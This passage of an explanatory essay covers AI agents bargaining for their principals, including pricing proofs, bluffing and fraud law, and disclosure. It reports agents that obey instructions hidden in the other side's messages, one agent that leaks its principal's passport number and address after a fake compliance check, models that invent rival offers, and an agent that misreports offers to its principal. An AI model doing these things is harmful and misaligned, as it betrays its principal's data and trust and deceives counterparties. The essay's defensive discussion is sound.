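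Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in them, while dominant agents claimed more. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Curhan thinks warmth may matter less if one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay at the table however badly the other treats it. One of the agents that claimed the most value relied on prompt injection.

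Models newer than GPT-4o-mini can also fall for this tactic. In Liu's tests of open-weight models from 2025 and 2026, agents followed instructions hidden in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them. One agent gave away its principal's passport number and home address after a fake compliance check. Separating prices from words, as the freight system does, makes it possible to keep the limit out of the prompt, but this protects only the limit. A deployer should also withhold deadlines, personal details and anything else the agent doesn't need.

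Legitimate research into the other side's alternatives can be wasteful too. In *On the Value of Transparency and Information Acquisition in Bargaining*, Gehrig, Levínský and Güth (2019) let proposers buy information about the responder's outside option, and proposers bought too much in every scenario. Responders accepted more offers when they could see whether the proposer had bought information. A marketplace might therefore show each side which data services the other side's agent has used.

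### Proving a claim

Xie distinguishes between proving what an agent knows and proving which rule it follows. The owner's agent might have an inspection report showing that the laptop's battery is almost new, and proving that the report is genuine could justify a higher price. The agent could also prove that it sets its price by a published formula, without using the buyer's browsing history. That proof would reveal nothing about the laptop, but it would rule out one way of exploiting the buyer.

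Neither proof shows what the owner would lose by selling. If he publishes code that refuses every price below $700, the buyer can verify the refusal, but keeping the laptop may still be worth only $500 to him. The code is the kind of commitment Schelling described. A signed bid from the repair shop is better evidence of an alternative, if the buyer can confirm that the bid is still open and covers the same laptop.

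Both sides can become more flexible when one can prove which rule it follows. In one of Xie's examples, a product is worth either 1 or 3 to a buyer, and nobody knows which. If the seller cannot prove that it will restrain its pricing, it prices aggressively and the buyer requires an estimated gain of at least 25% of the product's value. If the seller can prove it, it prices less aggressively and the buyer requires only 5%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099, so the seller would pay up to 0.245 for the proof.

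Sellers may still buy too little proof, because some of the benefit goes to buyers who no longer need to investigate. They may also buy too much if the proof mainly helps them charge more. In Xie's model, ordinary disclosure changes beliefs only if whoever makes a false claim loses something by it. A laptop buyer with a weak fallback gains $150 if the owner believes her false claim of a $300 fallback. If the marketplace checks one claim in ten, it needs a penalty of more than $1,500 to deter her.

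### Where bluffing becomes fraud

American law generally treats a false rival offer more seriously than a bluff about one's limit. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact to third parties. Under the official comment, estimates of value and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily do not count as statements of material fact. A lawyer for the laptop's owner could therefore usually say that the owner won't take less than $700 even though he would take $600, but could not invent another buyer who has offered $700.

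The Model Rules, a template that states adapt, cover only lawyers, but fraud law covers everyone. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly obtained a higher rent by inventing an offer from someone else. In *United States v. Weimert* (2016), a federal appeals court overturned the wire fraud convictions of a bank executive who had misled both sides of a deal about their negotiating positions. The court did not think federal fraud law covered deception about a party's preferences or bargaining limits.

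These rules are harder to apply when a model invents an offer that nobody told it to mention. Fraud usually requires knowledge or recklessness, and a deployer may have known nothing about the false statement. The deployer may still face other claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. A deployer can reduce the risk by letting the agent mention only alternatives from a list that the principal has confirmed.

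Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which generally applies from August 2, 2026, requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It does not require an agent to reveal its fallback, and this duty to inform people has little bearing on two agents bargaining with each other.

EU consumer law also requires businesses to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price, and it prohibits them from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect a purchase. The laptop's owner would normally be a private seller, so these duties may not apply to him, but they could apply to a refurbishing company that sells the same laptop through the same agent.

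### Telling the principal, the other side or a regulator

The strongest case for disclosure is to the principal. She needs to know which walk-away price her agent is using, which alternative that price is based on and what would change it, because she may be the only person who can spot a mistake. The agent's account may be unreliable. In 27% of episodes in Liu's tests, gpt-oss-20b sent its principal an amount for approval that the other side had not offered. The figure was at most 7% for the other models. The software should therefore show her the offer from the log next to the agent's summary.

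Restricting what the principal sees during the talks has some advantages. Constant updates could take more of her time than the agent saves, and the agent's limit is no longer a credible commitment if she can change it whenever she likes. A principal who wants such a commitment can review the limit before the talks start and get a full report afterwards.

An agent that discloses a strong, provable alternative can get a better price and may save both sides from pointless talks. But disclosure can also expose confidential business information, and a capable opponent that knows the agent's exact limit can push for a deal close to it. An agent with a weak fallback has little to gain from volunteering it, but if asked, declining to answer is safer than inventing a stronger fallback.

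A neutral intermediary can use information that the parties would not give each other. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested this with people negotiating the sale of a fictional web domain. After some of the pairs had reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person confidentially and proposed a revised agreement. The revision replaced the original only if both accepted.

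Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals, and most of the changes were to payment, timing and the transfer of the domain. People in these pairs rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in pairs without the intermediary. Some of that difference may come from the extra attention of being interviewed, since the other pairs had no interview.

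People might speak more freely in the second negotiation because the first agreement becomes the fallback, so neither person can use new information to force a worse price on the other. Once the laptop's price is fixed at $750, the buyer can admit that she needs it tomorrow, and the owner that he would like to get rid of it today. Before they agreed on a price, either admission could have cost the person who made it money.

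This works only if the intermediary keeps the information confidential and has no stake of its own. A marketplace that earns a commission might favour whichever revision brings it more money. The parties would also disclose less if they expected to bargain again, because what they reveal today could affect the next price.

A regulator has less need to know the fallback in an ordinary sale, but access to records of it would help the regulator investigate invented offers and check whether a marketplace sets its users' limits too low or sellers' agents share information to keep prices high. The records need not affect the deal, because the other side would not see them. But a regulator cannot tell from a log whether keeping a laptop is worth $500 to someone, and a central database of walk-away prices would be a valuable target for hackers.

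Keeping the records with the deployer would avoid most of that danger. At the start of the talks, the software could save the limit and the evidence for each alternative in a file, then send the regulator a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone edited it. The regulator would ask for the file only after a complaint or in a random audit. If the owner's agent had claimed a $700 bid, an investigator could check whether the bid was in the file and call the repair shop.
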